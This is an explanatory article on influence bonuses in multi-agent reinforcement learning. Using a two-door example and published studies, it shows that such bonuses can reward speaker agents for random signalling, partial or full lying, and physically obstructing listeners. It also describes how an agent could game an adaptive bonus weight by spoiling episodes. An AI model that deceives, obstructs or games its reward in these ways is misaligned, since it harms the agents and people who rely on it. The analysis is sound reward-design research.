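# Constraining influence bonuses by task reward and listener benefit

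## How influence bonuses work and how agents exploit them

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes its environment, acts, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action for every observation. The agent's return is the sum of its future rewards, discounted so that later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment at the same time, and each agent's rewards depend partly on what the others do.

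Cooperation is hard to learn in this setting because an agent that helps another often gets no reward for it, or gets it so much later that training never connects the two. One remedy is an influence bonus, which is extra reward an agent receives for changing what another agent does. The agent that earns the bonus is called the speaker, whether it acts through messages or through ordinary actions such as walking somewhere. The agent whose behaviour changes is called the listener. The task reward is the reward that the environment gives for the task itself.

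An influence bonus rewards a speaker for changing a listener's actions, whether or not the change helps the listener. The speaker can therefore earn it with useful signals, but also with erratic, deceptive or obstructive behaviour.

### What the bonus measures

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the bonus its standard form. (Jaques and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning the following year.) They set the speaker's reward at each step to

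r = αe + βc

where e is the task reward, c is the influence bonus, and α and β are weights that the designer picks.

To get c, the training program first looks up the listener's policy given what the speaker actually did. Then it swaps in the other actions that the speaker could have taken, works out the listener's policy in each case, and averages these policies, giving more weight to the actions that the speaker takes more often. The average serves as the baseline: roughly, how the listener would act if it knew nothing about the speaker's choice. The bonus is the distance between the two. Write a for the speaker's action, b for the listener's, and z for everything the listener sees and remembers at that moment. Then

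c(a) = KL[ p(b | a, z) ‖ p(b | z) ], with p(b | z) = Σ p(a′ | z) p(b | a′, z), summed over the speaker's possible actions a′.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another: KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p(b) log( p(b) / q(b) ). It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the bonus is never negative. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. If there are several listeners, the speaker receives the sum of the bonuses for each one. Jaques and colleagues also tried other divergences and found that the choice made little difference.

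They tested the bonus in two five-agent games in which short-term greed ruins the group. In Cleanup, somebody has to clean a river before apples will grow. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left. Agents with the basic bonus ended with a collective reward of 190 in Cleanup, against 89 for agents without it, and 1,073 in Harvest, against 485. One Cleanup speaker behaved as a designer would hope: it moved only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside the neighbour's own field of view.

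Those scores come from the best settings of a hyperparameter search, with five random seeds each, so they show the bonus's potential more than its typical effect. A master's thesis, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, combined curiosity with an influence-style reward in the same two games and found no conclusive evidence that such rewards changed the outcome much. Later work still uses the approach. *PIMAEX*, by Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), draws on both influence and curiosity for a reward meant to improve exploration. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula closely related to the one above, giving an agent a weighted bonus, on top of the team's reward, when its action moves certain parts of the environment further than its average action would.

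### Why the listener's gain drops out

The bonus for a single action is a divergence. Its average over all the speaker's actions is a more familiar quantity, and the proof takes two lines. Weight each c(a) by how often the speaker takes that action, and write out the divergence:

Σ p(a | z) c(a) = Σ p(a | z) p(b | a, z) log( p(b | a, z) / p(b | z) )

On the right the sum runs over both a and b. The product p(a | z) p(b | a, z) is the joint probability p(a, b | z), and multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by p(a | z) turns it into the joint probability divided by the product of the separate ones:

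= Σ p(a, b | z) log( p(a, b | z) / ( p(a | z) p(b | z) ) ) = I(A; B | z)

This is the definition of the mutual information between the two agents' actions: the number of bits that knowing one action gives, on average, about the other. An equivalent form is handier for calculation. Mutual information equals H(B) − H(B | A), where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. So it is the uncertainty about the listener's action before anyone knows the speaker's action, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. (Jaques and colleagues add that whether a trained speaker really ends up maximising this depends on how the learning goes.)

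The mutual information formula uses only action probabilities, not the speaker's or the listener's reward. If two of the listener's actions were swapped throughout, so that it did the harmful thing wherever it used to do the helpful one, the mutual information would stay the same.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2022) found this problem in practice in *PMIC*. In their example, two agents score 11 points for jointly rescuing animal A, 7 for B and 5 for C, and lose 30 if one goes for A and the other for B. Agents that always rescue C together coordinate perfectly, but on the wrong animal. Li and colleagues measured the dependence between the agents with two existing methods that maximise mutual information, and found it as high for the worse rescues as for the best one, sometimes higher. Agents trained with those methods also settled on the worse rescues more often than agents trained with the method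 that Li and colleagues proposed. Both agents in this game share one reward, and neither lies or obstructs. If mutual information can mislead even there, there is little reason to think it would be safe between agents whose interests differ.

### The Box Trapped test

Jaques and colleagues ran a check that seems to address the worry. In a small environment called Box Trapped, one agent sits in a closed box. The other can eat apples, which never run out, or use a special action to open the box. Once its training had settled, the free agent opened the box in 0% of trajectories (complete runs of the game) without the bonus and in 88% with it, usually within the first few steps. In the run they plotted, the bonus spiked when the box opened.

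This striking result shows that the bonus makes an agent do things to other agents that it otherwise wouldn't. But it is weak evidence that the bonus makes agents kind, because the environment offered only one dramatic thing to do to the other agent, which happened to be rescuing it. The agent also gave up almost nothing by opening the box, since the apples would still be there a moment later.

In a variant of this environment, both agents start outside, and the speaker can lock the listener in instead of letting it out. A listener that was heading for the apples can no longer reach them, so its next actions differ from what they would have been, and the divergence is large. The formula has no term that would make this worth less than the rescue. If the speaker earns the bonus over many steps, it may have some reason to let the listener out again later, because a trapped listener has few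 actions left to influence. But the speaker would earn more from a door it can open and shut at will than from one that stays open.

Jaques and colleagues described the effect of opening the box as "in this case, prosocial", and in discussing the method's limits they wrote that "it may be possible to influence another agent in a non-cooperative way". They thought influence through messages avoided this problem, because a listener can ignore a message that does not help it.

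### Two doors

A small example lets us calculate the gap between influence and benefit. A listener chooses between two doors, one of which hides a reward of 1. The reward is behind the left door in 85% of rounds and behind the right door in the other 15%. A speaker knows where the reward is and sends the message "left" or "right". The listener follows the message with a fixed probability of 0.9 and otherwise takes the other door. Without a speaker, the listener always goes left and receives an average reward of 0.85 per round. Rounds don't affect each other, so the listener's return is its expected reward in a single round. The speaker receives only the influence bonus (α = 0, β = 1), so its incentives come entirely from that bonus.

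An honest speaker sends "left" in 85% of rounds, so the listener goes left with probability 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78. The entropy of a 78–22 split is 0.760 bits. Given the message, the split is 90–10, with an entropy of 0.469 bits. The difference, 0.291 bits, is the speaker's average bonus. The listener finds the reward whenever it obeys, so it earns 0.90.

If the speaker instead ignores the doors and flips a fair coin to choose its message, the listener goes left half the time. Its action then has one full bit of entropy, and the bonus is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Because the message is unrelated to the reward, the listener earns 0.50.

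A lying speaker always names the wrong door. The listener then goes left with probability 0.22 instead of 0.78, so the entropy and the bonus are the same as with the honest speaker. The listener finds the reward only when it disobeys, and earns 0.10.

| Speaker | Influence bonus (bits) | Listener's return | Change from having no speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Honest | 0.291 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
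| Coin-flipping | 0.531 | 0.50 | −0.35 |
| Liar | 0.291 | 0.10 | −0.75 |

The last column shows the listener benefit, with "no speaker" as the baseline. The bonus does not track this benefit. The liar and the honest speaker receive the same bonus, and the coin-flipper, which tells the listener nothing about the doors, receives nearly twice as much as either.

A speaker would drift from honesty to noise because the rarer message gets a larger bonus, a difference the averages don't show. When the speaker is honest, the common message "left" gets a bonus of only 0.072 bits, because the listener was mostly going left anyway. The rare message "right" gets 1.533 bits, about twenty-one times as much. An honest speaker can therefore raise its bonus right away by sending "right" in some rounds where the left door gives the reward. The more often it does this, the smaller the bonus for "right" becomes.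 The two messages get equal bonuses only when the speaker sends each half the time.

The bonus depends on which messages the baseline averages over. The baseline above averages over the messages the listener might have received, given what the listener knows, and the listener does not know which door pays. If the average instead used the speaker's own policy after the speaker had seen the doors, an honest speaker could have sent only one message, so the baseline would equal the listener's actual policy and the bonus would be exactly zero. The liar would also get zero, but the coin-flipper would still get its 0.531 bits.

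### Noise

The coin-flipper earns the most because its randomness raises the mutual information between messages and actions. This mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either, a bound that *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) uses to normalise its measure of communication. A predictable speaker's messages have little entropy, so it can earn only a small bonus. The honest speaker's messages have an entropy of 0.610 bits, compared with 1 bit for the coin-flipper's. When one door nearly always holds the reward, an honest speaker sends nearly the same message every time, and its bonus shrinks toward zero.

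A well-known related problem for single agents is the "noisy TV", in which an agent rewarded for surprise sits in front of random static. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) works out an exact case. At startup, an agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting a machine, which reveals whether its alarm will ever ring, and playing with a display that shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. If the agent is rewarded for surprising observations, every optimal policy skips the inspection, however patient the agent is. The same holds if it is rewarded for empowerment, its ability to affect its own future observations, because the display responds to button presses.

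The influence bonus is most closely related to empowerment, and Jaques and colleagues call theirs a social form of it. Empowerment is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could reach, so it depends on what the agent could do, whereas the influence bonus depends on what the speaker actually does. In the two-door example, that maximum is 0.531 bits whatever the speaker does, so rewarding it would not favor the coin-flipper's noise over honest speech, or honest speech over lying.

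Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) address random messages more directly in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, although they were trying to get communication started, not to stop cheating. They reward the speaker when its messages vary from one situation to another but are fairly predictable within each. The reward is based on the mutual information between the message and the speaker's own experience. Maximising this quantity directly trained badly, so in practice they aim for a moderate level of randomness within each situation. In the two-door example, the plain mutual information is zero for the coin-flipper and 0.610 bits for the honest speaker. It is also 0.610 bits for the liar, because a message that is always wrong depends on the doors just as much as one that is always right. And if the speaker can see a coin lying on the floor, it can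 report the coin and get a full bit. Eccles and colleagues say that most policies that maximise such rewards do not do well at the task, and that most ways of acting on messages hurt performance.

### Deception

*Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a review of the risk with no experiments of its own, quotes Bond and Robinson's definition of deception as "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". The pure liar in the table only partly fits this definition, because its messages are false but it earns no more than the honest speaker. Since both receive the same bonus, even a slight reason to mislead, such as a task reward that rises when the listener loses, would make lying more rewarding than honesty, and the speaker would lose no influence by lying.

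Lying part of the time is different because the bonus itself rewards the lies. Suppose a speaker always tells the truth when the right door has the reward, and lies in about 41% of the rounds when the left door has it. It sends each message half the time and so earns the full 0.531 bits, without choosing its message at random in every round. The listener earns 0.62, which is the most it can earn with any speaker that maximises the bonus in this example. The least it can earn is 0.38, and every such speaker leaves it worse off than silence would.

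Chelărescu warns more broadly about methods that let agents shape each other's learning, including the influence bonus. The danger is that a listener is led away from its own interest without detecting it. A listener that learns might well detect this in a game as simple as this one, where it can compare its reward with the 0.85 it would get by always going left. The comparison is much harder in a long game with many agents.

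### Obstruction

An agent can influence a listener without sending a message, so the listener doesn't have to believe anything. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) describes a video-game experiment in which a computer-controlled character picks actions that keep its own options open and reduce the player's. The character's objective also includes a small term for its influence over what the player perceives. On a platform surrounded by lava, the character walks up to the player and blocks the player's way. When it can push, it pushes the player into the lava and stops the player from climbing back. When it can also heal, it still pushes the player in, then heals the player just enough to stay alive, but not enough to reach the platform.

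This example illustrates influence bonuses but does not test them. The character plans its moves instead of learning them, and most of its behaviour comes from a term that penalizes the player's freedom, which the bonus of Jaques and colleagues does not have. Only the healing carries over to influence bonuses. It comes from the term that rewards the character for keeping its own options open, since the character can still control a living player. When Guckelsberger and colleagues reduced the weight of this term, the character let the player die.

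The speaker in the two-door example could also gain influence through obstruction. In this version it sends no messages but can bar the left door before the listener arrives, and the listener goes right only when the left door is barred. A speaker that bars the door at random in half of the rounds completely determines the listener's action and earns a full bit, which is the maximum with two doors and almost twice what the coin-flipper earned. The listener's return is 0.50, the same as with the coin-flipper. A listener that has learned to distrust every message could go back to choosing left and earning 0.85, but it cannot go left when the door is barred.

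## Setting and scheduling the weight of the bonus

The simplest remedy is to keep the influence formula but reduce its weight. In r = αe + βc, where e is the task reward and c is the influence bonus, the ratio β/α determines which behaviour earns the most reward, because doubling both weights only doubles every total. If misleading the listener lowers the speaker's task reward, a small enough ratio makes that loss outweigh the gain in influence.

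### How small the ratio has to be

Suppose the speaker and listener in the two-door example share the payoff, so that the speaker gets a task reward of 1 whenever the listener finds the reward. An honest speaker then averages 0.90α + 0.291β per round, and a coin-flipping speaker averages 0.50α + 0.531β. Coin-flipping lowers the average task reward by 0.40 and raises influence by 0.240 bits, so honesty scores higher when β/α is below 0.40 / 0.240, or about 1.67.

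That limit is too high, because a speaker can also lie only occasionally. When the left door has the reward, an honest speaker's "left" earns a bonus of 0.072 bits, while "right" would earn 1.533, a gain of 1.461 bits. The lie lowers the listener's chance of success from 0.90 to 0.10, a loss of 0.80. Lying therefore benefits the speaker once the ratio exceeds 0.80 / 1.461, or about 0.55, which is a third of the first limit.

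Each further lie makes "right" less surprising and so less valuable, which means the speaker settles on lying some of the time. If it lies in a fraction q of the left-door rounds and is otherwise truthful, the listener goes right with probability p = 0.22 + 0.68q, and the speaker's average total is

α(0.90 − 0.68q) + β(H(p) − 0.469)

where H(p) is the entropy of a split between p and 1 − p. Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 1 / (1 + 2^(α/β)), from which the best rate of lying follows.

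| β/α | Left-door rounds in which the speaker lies | Listener's return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 36% | 0.65 |

The listener earns 0.85 without a speaker, so it would be better off alone once the ratio passes about 0.70. At a ratio of 1.67, where honesty still ties with coin-flipping, the best speaker already lies in about a quarter of the left-door rounds.

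These limits exist only because the speaker shares the payoff. If its task reward doesn't depend on the listener's choice, any positive β is enough to make it maximise influence. If it earns 1 when the listener errs, the honest speaker averages 0.10α + 0.291β and the liar 0.90α + 0.291β. The liar is ahead by 0.80α whatever β is, so no weight makes honesty the better strategy. A larger β pushes this liar towards using both messages equally often, which raises the listener's return from 0.10 to at most 0.38.

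The limit also depends on the task and the listener. If the reward behind the door were 10 instead of 1, every threshold above would be ten times as high. The first lie would start to benefit the speaker at a ratio of 2.46 if the listener followed messages only 60% of the time, and at 0.40 if the listener always followed them. A speaker that bars the left door also has a limit of 0.40, because it is in the same position as one with an obedient listener. A ratio that is safe while the listener is sceptical can become unsafe once the listener learns to trust the speaker.

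### The weights that Jaques and colleagues found

In practice, designers pick the weight by trial and error. Jaques and colleagues ran a random search over the weight, β, and other settings in Cleanup and Harvest. In both games, an agent gets 1 point per apple and can fire a beam that lowers its own score by 1 point and the score of any agent it hits by 50. In Cleanup, an agent cannot pick apples while it cleans the river. Each agent's task reward is its own score, so harming a listener doesn't automatically lower the speaker's task reward.

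The experiments also covered two other versions of the basic bonus. One rewards agents for influencing others through messages. In the other, each agent learns a model that predicts what the others will do, and uses it to estimate its own influence. The table gives the best weights and the final collective rewards. It also includes agents without the bonus and an earlier method, inequity aversion, which penalises agents when their rewards differ too much from the group's.

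| Method | Best β, Cleanup | Best β, Harvest | Final reward, Cleanup | Final reward, Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | – | – | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | – | – | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 0.146 | 0.224 | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 2.752 | 4.825 | 166 | 951 |
| Learned model of other agents | 0.620 | 2.521 | 392 | 588 |

The largest of these weights is 33 times the smallest, probably in part because the versions measure influence differently. In Cleanup, the best basic run used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds one bit. In Harvest, it used a score for the single action that the listener took. The other versions used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the message version, the bonus also trains only the part of the network that chooses messages, and in Cleanup the search set the task weight for that part to zero. So being below the two-door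 limit of 0.55 doesn't show that a weight of 0.146 is safe.

Of the three versions, the learned model does best in Cleanup and worst in Harvest, where it also scores lower than inequity aversion. The Harvest figures leave out runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer competitor makes it easier for the other agents to harvest sustainably and inflates the group's score. Jaques and colleagues also multiplied the collective reward by a measure of equality, and the influence agents still scored higher.

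To check robustness, they averaged over the five best settings for each experiment, and the advantage held. This suggests that the advantage doesn't depend on small differences between good settings, but it doesn't show what happens when β is badly chosen, because the search had already excluded the bad settings. They wrote that cooperation may depend on "tuning the trade-off between environmental and influence reward".

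Sharing the payoff, which made honesty possible in the two-door example, doesn't protect every listener either. In a separate experiment, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent its own reward plus a fraction of everyone else's. The best fraction was 0.85 in both games, and collective reward rose. But in Cleanup they found no solution worth more than 20 points in which every agent finished above zero. A speaker trained this way can help the group while some listener gets nothing.

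### Fixed weights in team games

Other researchers have kept a fixed weight and changed what it multiplies. Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure the mutual information between an agent's action and another agent's next state. They calculate it as if the agent picked its action uniformly at random, so the bonus depends on the agent's situation, not on the action it takes.

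In the two-door example, this kind of bonus, like empowerment, would be the same for every speaker, so with a shared payoff honesty would be best at any β. The agent can still raise its bonus by seeking out situations where it has power over others. Du and colleagues illustrate strong influence with a robot that is close to another robot and in line with its direction of travel, where it could also easily obstruct the other robot. The agents in their experiments all share one task reward, so an obstructive agent would at least lose some reward itself.

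They tried weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 in a game where five predators chase prey, and 0.01 did best.

Two recent papers show that the range of workable weights can be narrow. Both use bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states, so they are evidence about weights in general more than about influence. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, sent eight agents through a narrow corridor, four from each end. A weight of 0.1 worked, while 0.02 and 1 both did worse. Their own method replaces the weighted sum with a constraint on task performance. Oh, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found an even narrower range in a simulated battle with 27 agents on one side. A fixed weight of 0.1 did about as well as their adaptive method,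 but at 0.3 training collapsed. Oh and Kim also co-wrote the corridor paper, so the two findings are not fully independent.

### Raising the weight or lowering it

*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning (2026)* argues against fixed bonus weights in general, because the right balance between bonus and task reward may differ across tasks, stages of training, and states of the environment.

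Jaques and colleagues start the weight of the bonus low and raise it linearly. For the basic version, they give a range of 20 to 350 million steps for the increase, and 140 million appears to have worked best in both games. They mention that raising the weight gradually sometimes delays improvement slightly. It also gives agents time to learn to move about and collect apples before the bonus carries much weight. Early influence is also hard to interpret, since a half-trained listener reacts to many things for no good reason.

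But the bonus is at full strength at the end of training, so the final policy is a compromise between task and influence. Suppose the ratio in the two-door example climbs steadily from 0 to 1, with a shared payoff and a listener that follows 90% of messages throughout. Honesty is the speaker's best policy for the first 55% of the climb. After that, lying is better, and by the end the speaker lies in 17% of left-door rounds. A listener that learns would make the timing worse, because it would have had a long run of honest messages from which to learn trust before the weight peaks, and trust lowers the ratio at which lying becomes the better policy.

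Lowering the weight has the opposite effect. The speaker may experiment with noise and lies early on, but the last stretch of training rewards only the task. If the speaker and listener share a payoff, the weight doesn't have to reach zero, because honesty is the speaker's best policy in the two-door example once the ratio falls below 0.55. If the speaker is rewarded when the listener errs, the speaker still has an incentive to make the listener fail after the bonus decays.

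The experimental support for lowering the weight comes from bonuses unrelated to influence. *ICPO (2025)*, which rewards a learner using its own confidence, compared a constant weight with linear decay and with two schedules that begin with a warm-up. Every schedule with decay beat the constant weight. Raising the weight first and then lowering it gave the most stable results. For an influence bonus, this schedule would combine the low starting weight used in Cleanup and Harvest with a low weight at the end of training.

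How fast to lower the weight seems to depend on how good the bonus is. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration (2025)* rewarded simulated robots for resembling an expert and reduced that reward at every step. Slow decay worked better when the expert was decent, while fast decay worked better when the expert was poor, because the robot could take what was useful and then rely on its own learning. Designers can often judge an expert in advance, but it is much harder to predict whether a speaker's influence will be helpful, which is an argument for lowering an influence bonus early.

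### What remains once the bonus is gone

A clean final objective helps only if the agent's behaviour follows it. *Value Internalization (2024)* tested this with an agent that received social reward from a caregiver. When the caregiver was removed after 6,000 episodes, the agent quickly unlearned the behaviour that had been rewarded. A second agent, which had learned an internal model of the caregiver's reward and continued to use it, kept behaving as before.

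*Alignment by Socialization (2026)* reports an equally sharp contrast between training with and without replay. Learners first picked up rules of conduct from humans, then trained in an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. Without replay, when the later training included no stored examples from the earlier phase, the probability of breaking the rules rose from below 0.001 to at least 0.999. With full replay, it stayed at or below 0.0001. When the order was reversed and 2,000 generations of task-only training came first, two of the learners, one of them a network with full replay, still broke the rules about 10% of the time after 20,000 generations with humans.

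Neither experiment removed an influence bonus, so they only suggest that a manipulative speaker would quickly stop manipulating once the bonus was gone, provided the task reward discouraged manipulation and old data didn't reinforce it. Many multi-agent methods train on stored experience, though, and if the stored rewards still include the bonus, setting its weight to zero in new episodes doesn't fully remove it.

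A convention between two agents can be harder to undo than one agent's habit. Suppose that the speaker sends random messages while the bonus is high, and the listener learns to ignore them and always go left. When the bonus disappears, the speaker shares a return of 0.85 whatever it says. Honest messages would help only if the listener started following them, and it has no reason to, because the messages have been random so far. Both agents can therefore continue this way indefinitely. Other conventions that outlast the bonus are harmless. If the speaker always named the wrong door and the listener learned to do the opposite, the listener would still choose the right door.

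If the speaker's task reward doesn't depend on the listener at all, the objective neither rewards nor penalizes manipulation once the bonus is removed. I expect manipulation learned under the bonus to last longest in this case.

### Weights that respond to performance

Instead of fixing a timetable, a designer can tie the weight to how well the agents are doing. Oh and colleagues lower the weight as the team's return rises:

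β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × σ(κ(R_target − R))

Here R is a running average of the team's return, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and κ sets how sharply the weight reacts to changes in R. In the corridor task, β_min is 0.1, β_max is 0.5, κ is 0.01 and the target return is 400. The weight therefore falls from about 0.49 when the average return is 0 to about 0.30 at 400 and 0.11 at 800, but never reaches zero.

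The method then adjusts the weight for each agent. An agent whose bonus is steady gets up to twice the common weight, and one whose bonus fluctuates a lot gets as little as a tenth of it. Over ten random seeds, the full method had the highest average return in the corridor, with less than a third of the variation of the best fixed weight. In both simulated battles, however, it was statistically tied with the tuned fixed weight. Adapting the weight seems to reduce the need for tuning and prevent some severe failures more than it raises the best achievable score.

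Oh and colleagues also prove that the weight settles at a single value if

κ(β_max − β_min) × (largest slope of return against β) / 4 < 1

and if the weight changes slowly enough for the agents to keep up. The proof does not guarantee that this value is a good one. Their rule assumes that a low return means the agents need to explore more. With an influence bonus, a low return may mean that the speaker is already manipulating the listener, and the rule then strengthens the incentive to continue.

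The two-door example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the payoff is shared with α = 1, β ranges from 0.2 to 2, the target return is 0.80, and the speaker always adopts its best policy for the current β. With κ = 50, the condition fails and there are two stable outcomes. In the first, β is about 0.21 and the speaker is honest. In the second, β is about 1.98, the speaker lies in 28% of left-door rounds, and the return is 0.71. If the running average starts at zero, as it does in the paper's method, β starts near its maximum and the agents end up in the second outcome. With κ = 5, the condition holds and there is only one stable outcome, with β near 1.2 and a return of 0.76, which is still lower than the return without a speaker.

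Nguyen, Le and colleagues, in *Social Motivation for Modelling Other Agents under Partial Observability in Decentralised Training*, published in 2023, raise a social bonus when performance falls. Their bonus pays an agent for keeping another agent in view, so that it can learn to predict it. It doesn't pay for influence. The weight is

½(tanh(−K_w Δ) + 1) − K_m log p

where Δ is the change in the worst return from one window of episodes to the next, and p is the probability that the agent's model gave to the other agent's actual action. The function tanh runs from −1 to 1, and they set K_w to 15 and K_m to 0.1. A falling return pushes the first part towards 1, a rising return pushes it towards 0, and poor predictions add a little more. When performance is flat, the first part is one half, so the bonus stays on even after learning has levelled off.

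One test compared fixed and adaptive weights for the social bonus in a game where two agents must each reach a landmark of their own colour, which only their partner can see. The team scored −17.39 without the social bonus, −16.82 with a fixed weight of 0.001, and −16.64 with the adaptive weight (closer to zero is better). When the social bonus was combined with an influence bonus, the fixed weight did better than the adaptive one (−16.53 against −16.71), although the margins of error are large enough that this could be chance.

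An agent could exploit this rule by letting its returns decline slowly and then recover suddenly. If the worst return falls by 0.05 in each of ten windows and then jumps back, the first part of the weight averages 0.74, compared with 0.50 for steady performance. A sudden drop followed by an equally sudden recovery gains nothing on average, because the high weight after the drop and the low weight after the recovery cancel out. Since the rule uses only the worst episode in each window, the agent could produce the slow decline by spoiling one episode per window and playing normally in the rest.

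Ordinary training probably wouldn't teach an agent this trick. Its return covers a single episode of 25 or 50 steps, so the larger bonus in later windows isn't credited to the episode the agent spoiled. The schedule of Oh and colleagues probably wouldn't teach it either, because every episode in a batch has the same weight and a bad episode gets no larger bonus than the others. The trick becomes worth learning if an agent's return spans many episodes. It could also spread without any agent learning it, if a designer runs many agents and keeps those with the highest total reward, including the bonus. Selecting agents on task reward alone would prevent that spread.

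## Keeping the bonus from changing the best task policy

A safe weight for the bonus depends on the task and on how much the listener trusts the speaker, so a designer would have to find it again whenever either changes. A stricter approach requires the speaker's best policy for the task to remain its best policy however large the bonus is. Researchers have tried to achieve this by constraining task return and by designing bonuses that cancel out over an episode (one complete run of the task). Both methods protect the speaker's performance on its own task, but this protects the listener only if the speaker does well when the listener does.

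### A constraint on task return

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, introduced a method called Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). "Intrinsic" is the usual word for rewards that come from the training program instead of the environment, such as influence and curiosity bonuses. EIPO's objective is to

maximise J_mix(π) subject to J_task(π) = J*

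Here J_task(π) is the expected return of policy π from the task reward alone, J_mix(π) is its expected return from the task reward plus the bonus, and J* is the highest task return that any policy can reach. Under the constraint, no bonus can make up for lost task reward, so the bonus affects only the choice among policies that reach J*.

To solve this problem, Chen and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device that replaces a constraint with an adjustable penalty. Call the multiplier μ:

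min over μ ≥ 0 of max over π of [ J_mix(π) + μ( J_task(π) − J* ) ]

A policy loses μ points for every point it falls short of J*. Since J_mix contains the task reward once, the speaker is in effect training on (1 + μ)e + βc, where e is the task reward and c is the bonus. So EIPO still uses a weighted sum, but the ratio of the weights, β/(1 + μ), changes in response to the shortfall.

Nobody knows J* in advance, so EIPO trains two policies. The task-only policy pursues task reward, and its return stands in for J*. The mixed policy pursues task reward and bonus together. Training alternates between them:

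1. The mixed policy acts in the environment, and the task-only policy learns from the resulting data.
2. When progress stops, the task-only policy acts and the mixed policy learns. Each action's score is e + βc + μA, where A is the action's advantage: how much more task return it brings than the task-only policy would average from that point.
3. At the end of the mixed policy's turn, the program updates the multiplier with step size η: μ ← μ − η[ J_task(mixed) − J_task(task-only) ].

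If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, the bracket is negative and μ rises. If it earns more, because the bonus led it to rewards that the task-only policy hadn't found, μ falls and the bonus counts for more. Chen and colleagues started μ at 0.5 and set η to 0.005. Because each policy learns from the other's data, the method works only while the two policies remain similar.

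In the two-door example, suppose the speaker and listener share the payoff and β is 1. When μ is 0.5, the ratio is 0.67, and the speaker's best policy is to lie in 6% of the rounds when the left door has the reward. Its task return is then 0.86, compared with 0.90 for an honest speaker. This shortfall raises μ to about 0.83, where the ratio falls to 0.55 and honesty becomes the best policy. If the listener later follows every message, honesty requires a ratio below 0.40, so μ has to rise to 1.5, but the designer doesn't need to know either limit.

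### Evidence from Atari games

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five training runs per game for each method. The curiosity bonus was random network distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching situations where a prediction network makes large errors. These are mostly unfamiliar situations. To compare two methods, they estimated the probability that a run of one outscores a run of the other in the same game.

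The plain bonus beat training on task reward alone with probability 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so on average it made no difference. EIPO beat task-only training with probability 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67), and beat a bonus that decays during training with probability 0.59. Another method rescales the game's own rewards to make them easier to balance against the bonus. It did slightly better than the plain bonus against task-only training, but EIPO beat it too.

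These mean scores show how much the results vary from game to game:

| Game | Task reward only | Plain bonus | Rescaled task reward | Decayed bonus | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |
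| Crazy Climber | 151,203 | 147,677 | 135,970 | 140,334 | 137,036 |

EIPO kept the bonus's benefit in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, and avoided its harm in James Bond. But in Gopher it lost a large benefit from the bonus. It also scored lower than task-only training in about a dozen games, usually by a small margin, so the constraint holds only approximately in practice.

On the 30 games where the plain bonus helped, Chen and colleagues report a mean score of 436 for EIPO and 385 for the plain bonus, on a scale where task-only training scores 1. Montezuma's Revenge, where the task-only score was close to zero, accounts for nearly all of both means. The medians, which are more informative, are 1.22 for the plain bonus, 1.13 for EIPO, 1.05 with rescaled task reward and 1.04 for the decayed bonus. The intervals for the plain bonus and EIPO overlap, so EIPO may perform slightly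 worse than the plain bonus in these games, or no worse.

A comparison with an existing method isolates the effect of the constraint, because that method also trains two policies and keeps them close together but doesn't require equal task return. Measured against task-only training, the existing method did no better than the version with rescaled task reward. Chen and colleagues also tried five bonus weights in each of six games, and EIPO outperformed the plain bonus even with this tuning.

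All of these are single-agent tests of a curiosity bonus. It is an inference that EIPO would also work for influence bonuses, and there are reasons to doubt that it would work equally well.

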